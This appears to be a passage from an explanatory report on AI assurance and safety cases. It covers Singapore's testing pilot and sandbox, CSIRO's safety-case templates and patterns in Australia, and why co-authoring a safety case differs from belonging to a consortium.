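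AI Verify Foundation also advised testers to look at the steps inside an application as well as the final output. If one of the hospital letters in the earlier example gives the wrong dose, the model may have misread the patient's record, or the software may have fetched another patient's record. A test of the finished letter would catch the error in both cases but not show which part to repair.

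The two most common ways to mark the results were human review and a second language model acting as judge. The foundation considered AI judges necessary because people cannot review thousands of answers, but only if the judges were carefully designed and regularly compared with human reviewers. The safety institute worked with Canada's institute to check whether AI judges are consistent across languages. A judge that is stricter in Malay than in English would give misleading results for a product that works in both.

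The testing company AIQURIS, a participant in the pilot, claims roots in the older safety profession. It says on its website that it carries on the legacy of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company that goes back more than 150 years. *Stronger AI assurance through expert testing partners*, AIQURIS's account of the pilot, describes an assessment of UltraScale, a platform for building AI applications without writing code. AIQURIS listed the risks, turned them into measurable controls and linked them to international standards. Its partner AIDX then tested how the system behaved, including in several languages.

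This sequence covers a good part of a safety case. A full case would also need an argument that the list of risks is complete and that passing the tests is enough. It would also need checks on whether the organisation follows proper processes, but the pilot required technical testing and excluded such checks. A company with excellent test results and a poor safety culture could therefore have completed the pilot without difficulty. AIQURIS is describing its own product, so its account is better evidence of what it set out to do than of how well it did it.

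The pilot led to a permanent programme in July 2025, which the OECD's database of AI policies lists as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). IMDA also drafted a voluntary starter kit for testing applications that covers four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. Later participants have included the Singapore Academy of Law, whose legal research tool went to the firm Resaro for testing. Mistakes in such a tool can be serious, but testing it is very different from certifying safety-critical equipment such as a railway signal.

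TechNode Global reports that the institute will work with IMDA and Microsoft on a newer project, which looks at how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models for safety and security tests. Power and water companies employ people who know how their systems fail, so the project could bring together the two kinds of expertise that Singapore has so far kept in separate programmes.

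### Australia's research agency and its templates

Australia's AI Safety Institute is the youngest of the five. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which described it as "currently being established" when Australia and Britain agreed in May 2026 to share expertise on AI risks and testing. The institute concentrates on advanced and frontier models, takes part in joint tests with other countries, and advises regulators. Its *About us* page lists the national science agency, CSIRO, as one of its technical partners, but does not describe CSIRO's role or mention safety cases.

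CSIRO already had researchers working on them, including most of Lee and colleagues, who published their templates in January 2026. They drew on the British cyber template and Cârlan's work, and wanted developers to be able to apply the templates to many kinds of AI.

Lee and colleagues reviewed about 3,100 search results and sorted the parts of a safety case into types. A claim can assert a property, state a constraint or describe a capability, as the British claim that a model cannot hack does. They list five types of argument and seven types of evidence, and one part of a real safety case can fit several types. They sorted the parts this way partly to keep companies from using the same word, such as "robustness", to mean different things.

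They also wrote four patterns, which are reusable pieces of argument for problems that come up often:

- Developers discover what a model can do only by testing it.
- Nobody has a reliable set of right answers to compare the model with.
- The model keeps changing after release.
- Somebody has to accept or reject the risk by reference to a threshold.

For the second problem, the developer argues from marginal risk, claiming that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. Suppose a government department uses AI to assess tenders, as in the paper's case study, and the AI wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 sound bids where officials rejected 12 (the numbers are invented). The old process was never certified, and 12 may have been far too many. The AI's mistakes may also fall mostly on small firms with unusual paperwork, whereas the officials' mistakes were spread evenly. A developer who relies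 on the comparison still has to show that the baseline was acceptable and that the AI does not shift the harm onto others.

Safety engineers would probably object to another part of the paper, where Lee and colleagues see a shift from justifying a system by its design to justifying it by its behaviour. That sounds like the reliance on tests that Feakins and colleagues criticised. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Lee and colleagues write that behaviour matters as well as design, and they want the safety case to keep changing throughout the system's life.

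The paper also proposes three tools for managing safety cases. Developers would use a builder to assemble a case and update it after each round of testing. A government body or an accredited outside firm would use a validator to check that the case is complete and the evidence genuine. A registry would store approved cases so that overseers could compare versions. A safety institute with partners who know how to certify products could reasonably do the checking, but Australia has not announced that its institute will.

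CSIRO's researchers have some personal contact with the government's AI safety programme. Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, opened the speech *AI Safety Forum* by acknowledging Liming Zhu, one of the paper's senior authors. The institute sponsors that forum. But the templates count as CSIRO's work, because no author lists the institute as an affiliation and the paper came out while the institute was still being set up.

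### Membership and authorship

None of the five institutes appears to have co-written a safety case with an established assurance body. The CSIRO paper is closest in subject but has no institute author. Murakami's survey has one, but it is not a safety case.

Membership in an institution differs from co-authorship because a member does not have to agree with any particular conclusion. Boeing can belong to the American consortium for years without taking a position on whether a model is safe. A co-author publicly endorses specific steps in an argument, so critics know whom to ask if one of them is wrong.

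Japan's café robot shows what authorship would add. Suppose the robotics group wrote a safety case claiming that the robot poses no unacceptable risk to guests. AIST's engineers might argue that it will not hit anyone, Kawasaki might supply the test records, and the institute might argue that the guardrails stop it from offering alcohol to children. A parent or regulator could then see who had judged the robot's guesses about age to be good enough, and on what evidence, which they cannot learn from the current list of members.

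Authorship also has a weakness, because an academic can put their name to a template without ever having to defend a product that hurts somebody. Membership can also provide what authors often lack, such as a real robot, a place to test it and a manufacturer who may act on the results. Nakabo's group already has these, and its members include a certification body. It could write a safety case for the café robot without recruiting anyone else, but it would first have to decide how much risk a guest should bear and who is responsible for that risk.
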